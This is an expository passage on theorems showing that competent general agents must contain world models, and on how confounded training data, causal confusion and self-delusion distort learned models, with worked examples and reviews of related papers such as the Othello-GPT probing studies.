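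The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. For every composite goal up to depth n, if the best achievable chance of completing the goal is M, the agent's chance must be at least (1 − δ) · M. An agent with δ = 0.1 therefore succeeds at least 72% of the time when the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same goal and history.

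### Reading a probability from either-or goals

Suppose an observer wants to know the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The observer gives the agent a composite goal with two branches:

- Start with action a. Then try a in state s a total of N times, and reach s′ at most k times.
- Start with a different action, b. Then try a in state s a total of N times, and reach s′ more than k times.

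The agent's starting action shows which branch it has picked. It then has little left to decide, because both branches require the same N attempts and chance determines their outcomes. Picking a branch is therefore a bet on how often the transition will happen.

The observer increases k until the agent switches to the "at most k" branch. Suppose N is 10 and the question is how many enrolled clients find work. In structure A, the chance of at most seven is 0.32 and the chance of at most eight is 0.62, so a perfect adviser switches at k = 8. In structure B, the chance of at most five is 0.37 and the chance of at most six is 0.62, so it switches at k = 6. Dividing k by ten gives 0.8 and 0.6. An adviser with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at the same values, because the wrong branch is always much less likely to succeed.

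The 2024 proof also used switching points, but its observer varied a mixture of interventions on the environment, whereas here only the goal changes.

Repeating the procedure for every s, a and s′ gives the whole transition function. With 20 states and five actions, there are 2,000 probabilities. If each goal has 50 attempts, a binary search needs about six questions for each probability, or about 12,000 in total. The observer doesn't need access to the agent's internals.

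### How accurate the recovered model is

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one for taking the action in s and one for the outcome, so N attempts need a depth of 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075. The bound is the same for an agent with δ = 0.9 that handles goals of depth 901. An agent can therefore fail to achieve most of its goals and still reveal an accurate model. With δ = 0.9, a deterministic agent may pick the worse branch only if that branch's chance of success is at least a tenth of the better one's. As the number of attempts grows, a shrinking share of the values of k meets this condition.

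Richens and colleagues also state that the error scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n) for small δ and large n, but this rate does not follow from the bound. For a perfect agent (δ = 0), the stated rate is of order 1/n, but the bound shrinks only as 1/√n. In the example, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0 lowers the bound only from 0.075 to 0.071.

The two results are compatible because they have separate proofs. The bound comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which is valid for any distribution and therefore often loose. The faster rate comes from approximating the number of successes with a normal distribution, which works only if N · P(1 − P) is large. The bound is loose in the example. With 50 attempts and P = 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at exactly k = 25, which puts the estimate within 0.01 of the true value.

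The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, the error bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, nearly five times P. An agent can therefore be competent at goals of this length without learning how likely a rare accident is.

Competence at every goal up to depth n is a strong assumption, but the proof uses only a small family of goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) describes an obstacle to guaranteeing competence at all goals, and considers agents whose competence is guaranteed for only some. Such an agent needs an accurate model only of the transitions that those goals test, and the model implied by its behaviour can be wrong about other transitions.

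Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods. The theorem supports the first claim only in a limited sense because, like the 2024 theorem, it shows that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Model-free training could still produce a general agent if the agent acquired the information during training. The theorem does imply that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment.

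### Agents with only immediate goals

An agent whose goals all concern the next state needs no such model. For example, an adviser might only ever be asked to influence what happens to the present client. In structure A, they enrol the client when the goal is for the client to find work. An observer can conclude that enrolling works at least as well as not enrolling, but this would also be true if the chances of finding work were 0.5 with enrolment and 0.1 without it.

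Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent with only immediate goals put no limits on any single transition probability. If all actions had the same effects, every policy would be optimal for immediate goals, whatever the probabilities were. Any policy is therefore compatible with any value of that probability from 0 to 1. Longer goals avoid this problem because the agent can bet on an action's outcome before seeing it.

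They add that no procedure can "even partially determine" the transition probabilities from such a policy. This is true of each probability by itself, but the policy does show which action is most likely to reach each set of states.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The researchers used simpler goals than in the proof, offering a choice between a series of successes and a series of failures. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

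| Training steps | Depth setting 10 | Depth setting 50 | Depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee for it. The method still worked fairly well for the agents with more training. Richens and colleagues also measured the longest goals each agent could handle with an average regret of at most 0.04. The error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of that length, as in the bound.

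However, these agents were all model-based. Each estimated the transition function from its training data and planned with it, although the recovery method used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a model that is already there, but it doesn't test the more surprising claim that agents trained without a model also contain one.

The remaining errors probably came mostly from the agents. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.2, an estimate from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, close to the error in the table. Asking about longer goals can't correct a mistake in what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues make the related point that if an agent is nearly optimal by its own model, but not necessarily in reality, the method recovers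 that model, whether or not it is right.

### Agents that choose at random

The theorem needs a stricter limit on δ for agents that choose partly at random, as many trained agents do. An adviser who picks a branch by coin flip succeeds half the time, which is at least half of the best possible success rate. The adviser therefore has a failure rate of at most 0.5 without knowing anything about the course.

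Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the transition function is still recoverable if δ is below 0.5. The upper bound on the error again shrinks as 1/√n, but it is higher. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, it is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A branch such as "at most eight of ten enrolled clients find work" covers 1,013 sequences of outcomes, and the number grows exponentially with the number of attempts. He uses goals with only two sequences, one all successes and the other all failures, much like the goals in the experiment.

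In structure A, a perfect adviser would choose a goal that requires seven successes in a row over one that requires a single failure, because the chance of seven successes is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, and the chance of a failure is 0.2. The adviser would choose the single failure over eight successes in a row, which have a chance of about 0.17. These two choices are enough to show that P is between 0.797 and 0.812.

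Cifuentes proves that, for deterministic agents with δ below 0.5, the error with such goals is at most of order (log n)/n. This improves on the general bound of Richens and colleagues, but not on their separate rate for perfect agents.

Nayebi allows random choices too, and replaces the worst case with an average. An agent can fail badly at some goals as long as its regret, averaged over all the test goals, is at most δ̄. Low regret still rules out frequent wrong bets. Suppose one branch succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that picks the worse branch with probability w has a regret of 0.75w, so a regret of 0.1 means w is about 0.13.

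The observer adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all values of k, subtracts one half and divides by N. Nayebi shows that the average error of this estimate is at most

t/√N + δ̄/c + O(1/N)

Here t and c depend on how close to even a bet must be for the proof to exclude it. If the proof excludes bets where the better branch has less than a 75% chance, t is about 1.73 and c is 2/3.

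The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get longer, so an average regret of 0.1 leaves a possible error of 0.15 at these settings. Some remaining error is unavoidable. For example, suppose every transition an observer tests has a probability of 0.5, and an agent treats a fifth of them as impossible but is right about the rest. The agent's average regret on long goals is about 0.1, and so is the average error in the recovered model. The assumption of Richens and colleagues excludes this agent because the agent fails almost completely at some goals.

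### When the agent sees only part of the state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it can't see the whole state. Cifuentes shows that his result for random choices also holds for such agents, provided the goals still refer to the true states. For example, an adviser who never hears what happens to former clients can still be given the goal that more than eight of the next ten find work. The adviser might achieve this goal and never find out, but would still need to know the course's effect to pick the better branch.

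This result depends on the type of goal. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts, and its only real decision is which branch to choose at the start. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered. It does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. For example, when every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for all such goals without knowing any transition probabilities.

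Nayebi uses goals about observations and doesn't require the agent to know the full transition function. In his tests, the agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a certain kind of observation. If its average regret is low, it rarely bets wrong when one outcome is clearly more likely, so it must be able to predict the more likely outcome for many series of actions.

Simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities. Suppose a hidden state determines whether all future observations will be 0 or all will be 1. The best bet is 0 whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To find the probability, an observer can offer the agent a choice between that bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance.

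With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the agent's average regret. Ten lotteries give a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret, and at most 0.15 if its average regret is 0.01. This recovers predictions for each test separately, but recovering a compact rule for how the predictions change over time requires further assumptions.

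A similar bet shows why such agents need memory. Suppose two equally common histories end with the same observation, but an event has an 80% chance after one and a 20% chance after the other. An agent that can't tell the histories apart wins only half of its bets instead of a possible 80%, so its regret is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. An agent with lower regret on these bets must remember something that distinguishes the two histories. The same reasoning applies when an environment switches between regimes in which opposite bets are best.

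### How much one goal reveals

All these results concern agents with many goals, but Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent with only one. They find the composite goals unnatural and instead use rewards, numbers attached to states that the agent adds up or averages over time. They start by treating every possible transition function as equally likely, then calculate how much an observer learns from seeing a deterministic policy that is optimal for a given reward.

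Knowing the optimal policy gives an amount of information about the environment equal to the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions, this is 20 · log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, for any reward that isn't the same in every state. There are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible policies. Each is optimal in an equal share of environments, because exchanging the effects of different actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore rules out all but one of these shares.

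Writing down the policy also takes 46 bits, so an optimal policy carries as much information about the environment as its length allows. But 46 bits can determine very little of a transition function with 1,900 independent probabilities. This is consistent with the result on immediate goals, because a comparison between actions can rule out some environments without limiting the value of any one probability.

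The calculation works only if the observer has no prior reason to expect one action to be better than another. If the observer already knows that keeping a valve open is best in every plausible environment, seeing a regulator keep it open provides no information. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent stores what it knows.

### Knowing the effects of one's own actions

A transition function gives the effects of an agent's actions only if choosing an action counts as an intervention. The mathematical setting assumes that it does, and Nayebi states this assumption explicitly. In a fully observed controlled Markov process, P(s′ | s, a) stays the same however the agent chooses its actions, so no hidden variable can influence both the choice and the result. If the probability of s′ after choosing a differs from its probability under do(a) by at most ε, the average error in the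 recovered interventional probabilities increases by at most ε.

Under this assumption, a competent agent can't have confounded beliefs about the transitions it is tested on. Suppose that structure B is true, but the adviser believes that an enrolled client has a 0.8 probability of finding work, which is the success rate of people who volunteered for the course. If asked whether more than seven of ten enrolled clients will find work, the adviser bets that they will. This bet succeeds 17% of the time and the opposite bet 83%, so the adviser's failure rate is at least 0.8. The theorem doesn't show how a competent adviser could have learned the correct probability, which can't be determined from the records alone.

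An agent with the right transition function can therefore apply the standard decision rule to the actions the function covers, without knowing the causal graph behind their effects.

### Where the transition function isn't enough

The transition function doesn't generally determine the causal relations between variables that change at the same moment. Richens and colleagues describe a state with two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y. A perfect agent can plan for any goal using the transition function, but almost every transition function is also compatible with Y causing X.

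A boiler has a lever and a dial. Lowering the lever gives an 80% chance of low pressure at the next step, and raising it gives a 10% chance. The dial always matches the pressure. The dial could be a gauge, so that the lever affects the pressure and the pressure moves the dial. Or it could be a control, so that the lever moves the dial and the dial sets the pressure. The transition function for the two lever positions is the same in both cases.

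| Chance of low pressure | Dial is a gauge | Dial is a control |
|---|---|---|
| Lever down | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lever up | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lever up, dial turned to low by hand | 0.1 | 1 |

An agent that only moves the lever can pursue every goal just as well without knowing what the dial does. Suppose the lever is up, the pressure has to be low at the next step, and the agent has time either to lower the lever or to turn the dial by hand. Turning the dial is certain to work if the dial is a control, but has only a 10% chance of working if it is a gauge. The transition function for the lever doesn't help the agent decide. If the agent averages over the two graphs, it should turn the dial only if it assigns a probability above 0.78 to the dial being a control.

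The same gap appears when something else changes the environment. Suppose the dial gets stuck at low. The lever still works normally if the dial is a gauge, but if the dial is a control, the pressure stays low whatever the agent does. The 2024 theorem covers this kind of change, which is why an agent that meets its conditions needs the causal graph. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They suggest that abilities might form a hierarchy like Pearl's, with different abilities requiring different amounts of causal knowledge.

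The size of the gap depends on what the agent can do. If turning the dial had been one of its actions from the start, the transition function would have included the effect, and the agent would have had to know it to be competent at long goals. An agent that can set most of the variables in its environment has to learn much of the causal graph just to know what its actions do.

Timing also affects what a transition function reveals about causes. If the dial lagged the pressure by one step, the transition function would show that the next reading depends on the present pressure. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that transition functions contain some causal information of this kind, but leave open exactly how much a competent agent must have.

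As Nayebi writes, his result and the 2024 theorem both reach the interventional level of Pearl's hierarchy, but they cover different interventions. His result covers the agent's own actions, while the 2024 theorem covers interventions on every variable that affects the utility.

Neither result covers counterfactuals in general. Nayebi gives an example with two actions, 0 and 1, and a hidden fair coin that lands on 0 or 1. In one model, the next state equals the coin. In the other, it equals the coin if the agent chooses 0 and the opposite if it chooses 1. Both actions lead to state 1 half the time in both models, so the transition functions are identical. Suppose the agent chooses 0 and reaches state 1. Choosing 1 instead would also have led to state 1 in the first model, but to state 0 in the second. This ambiguity disappears if transitions are deterministic, because the transition function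 then gives the state that each alternative would have produced.

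## What training data can teach a world model about actions

A competent adviser must know how the course changes a client's chance of work, but the theorems do not show how anyone could have learned this. Most world models learn from recorded sequences of observations and actions, with training adjusting the model to give high probability to whatever came next. A model trained this way can predict very well what usually follows an action and still be wrong about what the action causes.

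Training can push a model away from the right answer. Suppose structure B is true, so the chance of work under do(X = 1) is 0.6. A common training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Among people who enrolled, predicting 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.72 bits, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.85 bits. Training on the records therefore moves the model toward 0.8, and more records of the same kind bring it closer.

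### When a prediction is also an effect

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, state when a learned P(s′ | s, a) equals P(s′ | s, do(a)):

- Consistency: the outcome recorded after an action is the one that the same action would have produced if somebody had set it from outside.
- Positivity: every action has some chance of occurring in every relevant state, so the records show what each one leads to.
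- No hidden common cause: nothing outside the recorded state influences both the action and the outcome. Randomising the actions guarantees this.

If any of these fails, the model may still predict well, but we can't assume that its predictions are effects.

Consistency fails if "taking the course" means different things in the records and in the plan. Volunteers might have attended classes where employers came to recruit, while officials intend to enrol everybody in an online version. Positivity fails if nobody without a school certificate enrolled. The records then contain no information about how the course affects people without certificates, but a neural network will still output an estimate for them by extrapolating from people with certificates.

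Structure B violates the last condition. Recording the trait would fix this, but adding variables to the state makes positivity harder to satisfy. If everyone with the trait had enrolled, a model could not learn from the data how such people do without the course.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains an agent to do what an expert would do. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network that sees the light learns to brake when the light is on, and drives badly.

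The brake light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking very well because drivers brake for many video frames in a row. Suppose a driver brakes once every 200 frames, for ten frames each time. The rule "brake if the light was on in the last frame" matches the driver in 198 of the 200 frames. It fails only when the driver starts or stops braking, but a car that followed it would never start.

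Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the error because the light and the braking occur together in every recording of the expert. They stop occurring together only when the network drives, because its own past choices then determine whether the light is on.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. Imitators given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match those without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the other imitators but scored lower when they played. An earlier driving study they cite found the same pattern. The network that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert better than the network that didn't, but it drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied a lot.

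Their remedy treats the causes of the expert's action as unknown. Each of n input variables either is a cause or isn't, which gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so it contains a policy for every graph. Then they try some of these policies in the environment and use regression on the total rewards to work out which inputs to keep. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree.

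Trying policies took only tens of episodes in the two simplest tasks, while another imitation method needed about 1,500 to do as well in one of them. Asking the expert questions helped in the simple tasks but not in the video games.

Later methods are designed to need less interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) works from recordings alone, but assumes that the misleading input is the expert's previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) relies on the experimenter being able to choose where each episode starts, and hides inputs that might mislead the agent. *GABRIL* (2025) trains the network with data on where human demonstrators looked. All these methods add causal information that the demonstrations lack.

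Inputs that are not effects of the action can also mislead a model. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), researchers found the same problem in reward functions learned from human preferences in three robot tasks, even with many comparisons.

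### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

A different error can arise when a model generates actions and then reads them back as part of its input. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Shaking the foundations* with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert never sees where the prize is, but it correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

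When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, because the expert opened each box half the time. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is in the box it picked, although the true chance is one half. An expert's choice would have revealed where the prize was, and the model treats its own random choice in the same way. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. If θ is the location of the prize, P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), so choosing a box provides no evidence about what is in it. The model can still learn from the contents after the box is opened.

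The error can grow over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues also describe a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitating this expert starts with a probability of 0.2 that arm 3 is the best. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing:

| Treatment of its own pull | Odds that arm 3 is best | Probability |
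|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 1 : 4 | 0.20 |
| As evidence | 1 : 4 × (0.6/0.1) × (0.25/0.75) = 1 : 2 | 0.33 |
| As an intervention | 1 : 4 × (0.25/0.75) = 1 : 12 | 0.08 |

Each time the deluded model pulls an arm and fails, it doubles its odds that this arm is the best one. In one of the published runs, such a model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. The deluded model settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. In all three runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

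Language models face the same problem because their own words are actions and a user's words are observations. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, is told that it is tacos, and soon says cheeseburgers again. The assistant treats its earlier sentence as evidence about the menu, as if it had been written by someone who had read the menu. They expect the error to be negligible when the observations clearly reveal the hidden facts, and serious when the observations are ambiguous.

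The proposed remedy is counterfactual teaching. During training, the model predicts what an expert who knows the hidden facts would do, and then acts. The expert reveals the ideal action, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave that action. The model's own action stays in its history but isn't treated as the expert's, so the model learns not to infer anything about the hidden facts from it.

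This requires an expert who can respond during training. With recordings alone, training can't continue when the model opens box 2 where the expert opened box 1, because nobody recorded what would have happened next. Switching to a recording where the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, since the prize was in a different place. A larger dataset has the same gap. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

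### Models that leave out what the agent saw

An agent's own experience can also mislead it. Predicting every pixel of a future image takes a lot of computation, so many world models predict only rewards or a few other quantities. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows how these partial models can make wrong predictions.

In their example, an agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy is worth 1, hugging the grizzly is worth −0.5, and running away is worth 0. Staying at home is worth 0.6. The best the agent can do in the forest is to hug the teddy and run from the grizzly, which is worth 0.5 on average, so it should stay at home.

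Suppose the agent has hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies it met. Its model predicts the reward from the actions without considering the type of bear. Among past visits that ended in a hug, 90% involved a teddy, so the model predicts a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 for going to the forest and hugging. The agent therefore goes to the forest, although the real value of always hugging is 0.25.

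The hidden common cause is the bear, which the agent saw but which was missing from the model's training data. The better the agent's past choices, the more optimistic the model's predictions become. An adviser who interviews clients and mostly enrols the persistent ones would make the same mistake if they relied on a model trained only on enrolment and employment records.

Rezende and colleagues avoid this by giving the model a variable that lies between the agent's observation and its action. One choice is the intended action. The agent occasionally takes a random action instead, and the model learns the reward for each combination of intention and action. If the agent always intends to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, hugging is worth 1 when it intended to hug and −0.5 when it intended to run. Teddies and grizzlies are equally common, so the model's estimates are correct: 0.25 for always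 hugging and 0.5 for following the intention.

The random deviations are necessary because without them the agent would never hug after intending to run, and positivity would fail. With this correction, planning worked better in a simplified version of Pac-Man. In a simulated maze where food appeared at random on one side or the other, the corrected model predicted food about half the time, while the uncorrected model predicted it too often. The correction makes predictions reliable when the agent changes its policy, but not when something else changes the environment.

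### Random actions

An agent that chooses its actions at random, independently of everything it sees, satisfies two of the conditions. No hidden variable can influence its choices, and it eventually tries every action in every state it reaches.

Mixing a little randomness into ordinary behaviour only partly corrects a model's predictions unless the agent records which actions were random. Suppose coin flips decide whether people in a share σ of the population take the course, and everyone else chooses freely. If structure B is true and the records don't show who was randomised, the employment rate among people who enrolled is 0.8 − 0.2σ. With half of the population randomised, a model trained on these records predicts 0.7, which is still too high. If the records showed who was randomised, the model could use only those people and learn the correct rate of 0.6.

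*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) mixed random actions into demonstrations by groups of simulated agents, such as two that have to pass each other in a narrow corridor. More randomness led to more accurate causal graphs and better predictions when the agents later followed unfamiliar policies. At a given level of randomness, models with a causal graph generally predicted no better than a model without one, so the improvement seems to have come from the data.

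In Ghosh's setting, random actions supply combinations that coordinated agents would never have tried. They don't remove a hidden common cause, because Ghosh assumes that the agents' hidden intentions affect the next state only through their actions, all of which are recorded. Random actions can also disrupt the cooperation that the model is supposed to learn about, and they might be dangerous outside a simulation.

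### What text and video can teach

Videos are far more plentiful than recordings labelled with actions, and a model can learn to predict the next frame of a video without action labels. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that such a model averages over the behaviour in its training data, which limits its use for planning. Similarly, a model of the course records with enrolment left out would predict 0.6 for everybody, even if structure A were true. Training on video first may still help, because a model that already predicts how objects move may need fewer examples with actions.

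The course records can teach only correlations, but passive data can teach more when it includes descriptions of other people's experiments. Someone who reads that an official put two randomly chosen people on the course, and that both found work, should raise their probability for structure A exactly as if they had run the experiment themselves, provided they trust the report and know that the people were chosen at random. They must also allow for the possibility that only successful experiments get written up.

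Passive data can also teach an agent how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert in a simulated task with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph connecting the variables. The expert set each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then used what it had learned to maximize a chosen variable.

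In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. The network then acted by itself in episodes where D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented, found the new connection and used it, earning nearly the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler strategies, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value so far.

The network learned a method from passive data, but it had to intervene during the test to learn each new graph, because observing alone was not enough. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model trained only to predict text could apply experimental strategies to new cases after seeing a few examples with explanations.

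The imitation works partly because the expert in these recordings learns about each graph only from experiments whose results the network also receives. The expert who already knows where the prize is, by contrast, acts on information that its imitator doesn't have.

### Which variables a model can recover from pixels

In the examples so far, somebody has already divided the world into variables such as enrolment and employment. A robot's camera records only pixels, and no single pixel causes anything that matters for the robot's task. Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover useful variables from such data. Kori and Russo imagine a robot that pushes red and blue blocks around a table. Its model has to turn each image into objects, their attributes, and relations between them, such as one block leaning on another.

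Two models can fit the same images perfectly and still describe the table differently. Kori and Russo combine earlier results to list how far they can differ, given strong assumptions about how the images arise:

| Part of the model | Possible difference between models that fit equally well |
|---|---|
| All state variables together | Each variable may be a weighted sum of the other model's variables, plus a constant |
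| Objects | Their order, so that the red block is object 1 in one model and object 2 in the other |
| Attributes of one object | Weighted sums within that object, plus a constant |
| Causal graph | Any graph in the same Markov equivalence class |

A model can store objects in any order without harm, but mixing their variables may cause problems. Suppose a model stores a block's position and weight as their sum and their difference. Its predictions can still be perfect, because the two original numbers can be recovered. But changing the sum while holding the difference fixed changes both position and weight. An intervention on a learned variable therefore may not correspond to any action someone could sensibly take.

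De Haan and colleagues found that their remedy for causal confusion earned less reward after this kind of mixing. They rotated the input variables of one control task so that each new variable blended several old ones. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when the remedy relied on trial runs of policies, and from −140 to −165 when it relied on queries to the expert.

Mixing matters less to an agent that plans only with its own actions. Kori and Russo argue that if the transition function, the actions and the utilities all translate correctly from one description to the other, the best policies do too. Similarly, an agent could use the lever of the boiler in the previous section without understanding the dial. Their analysis assumes that no common cause is missing from both the images and the inferred variables, and they report no experiments.

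### Why an ensemble is not a belief about causal structure

A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several networks on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (2020) uses this idea to detect people for whom the data are too sparse to estimate an effect. The method is a reasonable test for failures of positivity, such as the people without school certificates, but it assumes there are no hidden common causes.

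Suppose we train ten networks on the course records, each with a different random sample. With 100 enrolled people per sample, their predictions for people who enrol are typically off from 0.8 by about 0.04. With 10,000, they are off by about 0.004. As the samples grow, the ten networks agree almost perfectly on 0.8, whether structure A or structure B is true. Their agreement shows that they have estimated P(Y = 1 | X = 1) accurately, but not whether this equals P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).

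At p = 0.3, someone unsure about the structure thinks the chance of work under do(X = 1) is 0.8 with probability 0.3 and 0.6 with probability 0.7, and no number of further records changes these probabilities. An agent that averages over ten such networks is therefore not averaging over causal models. To represent uncertainty about the structure, the networks would have to make different assumptions about hidden causes.

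Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, build an ensemble of this kind. Offline reinforcement learning tries to find a good policy from recorded experience, without new interaction. Each of their models includes a hidden variable that may affect both the recorded actions and their results, and each must reproduce the records. They call these models compatible worlds, and structures A and B are two examples. The variance in an action's estimated value then has three parts:

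total = aleatoric + epistemic + delphic

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, such as whether a particular person gets lucky, and epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data. Delphic uncertainty is the variance of an action's average value across the worlds compatible with the data, and it remains even with infinite data. Enrolling is worth 65 in structure A and 45 in structure B, so if the two are equally likely, its delphic uncertainty is 100.

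In practice, Pace and colleagues train a limited number of worlds with different network designs and different prior assumptions about the hidden variable. The measured disagreement depends on these choices because the records don't determine which compatible world is true. If every network happened to ignore its hidden variable, they would all give 0.8 again.

### Planning cautiously with confounded records

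Offline methods usually handle uncertainty through pessimism, lowering the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly. This protects an agent against failures of positivity, but it doesn't help in the course example. Half the population enrolled, so there is plenty of data and an ordinary pessimistic method would apply almost no penalty.

Pace and colleagues subtract a penalty for delphic uncertainty instead:

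adjusted value = estimated value − λ · delphic variance

where λ sets how cautious the agent is. If structures A and B are equally likely, enrolling has an adjusted value of 55 − 100λ and staying away has one of 50 − 100λ. Both options are equally uncertain, so the penalty doesn't change which is better. A temporary job worth 52 in both structures becomes the best choice when λ is above 0.03. Pace and colleagues report that their method improved decisions on a simulated benchmark for treating sepsis, and they also applied it to electronic health records.

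A variance penalty penalizes better-than-expected outcomes as well as worse ones, so it can violate dominance. Suppose structures A and B are equally likely, and one option is worth 50 in both, while a second is worth 50 in A and 90 in B. The second option is never worse, but its adjusted value is 70 − 400λ, so an agent with λ above 0.05 rejects it.

Methods based on bounds avoid this problem if they compare the options within each compatible world, as Kallus and Zhou's algorithm for treatment rules does. The intervals for individual effects in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) account for hidden causes, poor coverage and limited data together. Somebody still has to choose how much hidden confounding to assume, because the amount can't be determined from the records.

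Bounds also become less useful when a plan has many steps. Suppose a plan works only if five independent steps in a row succeed, and the records show only that each step's chance of success is between 0.4 and 0.9. The plan's chance of success is then between 0.01 and 0.59. A planner that guards against the worst case will usually reject such a plan and keep doing what the people in the records did, because the results of doing that are known.

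## Tests of trained world models

A model can fail to learn what the interventional rule requires even with suitable training data. An agent that uses the rule must represent the right variables, know how they are causally connected, assign the right probabilities to outcomes, and predict the effects of its own actions. Most experiments test only one or two of these requirements, and a model that meets one can fail another.

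### Finding and editing a board inside a language model

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white pieces on 64 squares. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, but it learned to continue games with legal moves.

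The researchers then tested whether the model kept track of the board. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a square was black, white or empty. The probes worked, but this alone doesn't show that Othello-GPT used the information. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activity to match a different board, and the predicted moves changed to suit it.

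Neel Nanda and others found in 2023 that the model represents the board more simply than the first probes suggested, if squares are labelled "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that a simple linear edit to this representation is then enough to change the predicted moves. It adds that versions of the model with few layers don't use their board representation to predict moves, so probing can mislead if no edit tests whether the model uses what the probe found.

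Later work extended these results. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that probes and edits also worked in a model trained on chess games, which suggests that internal board representations don't depend on large sets of artificial games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence that language models represent the Othello board, based on seven model families from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. Some of those models are larger and newer than Othello-GPT, but all are well behind current models.

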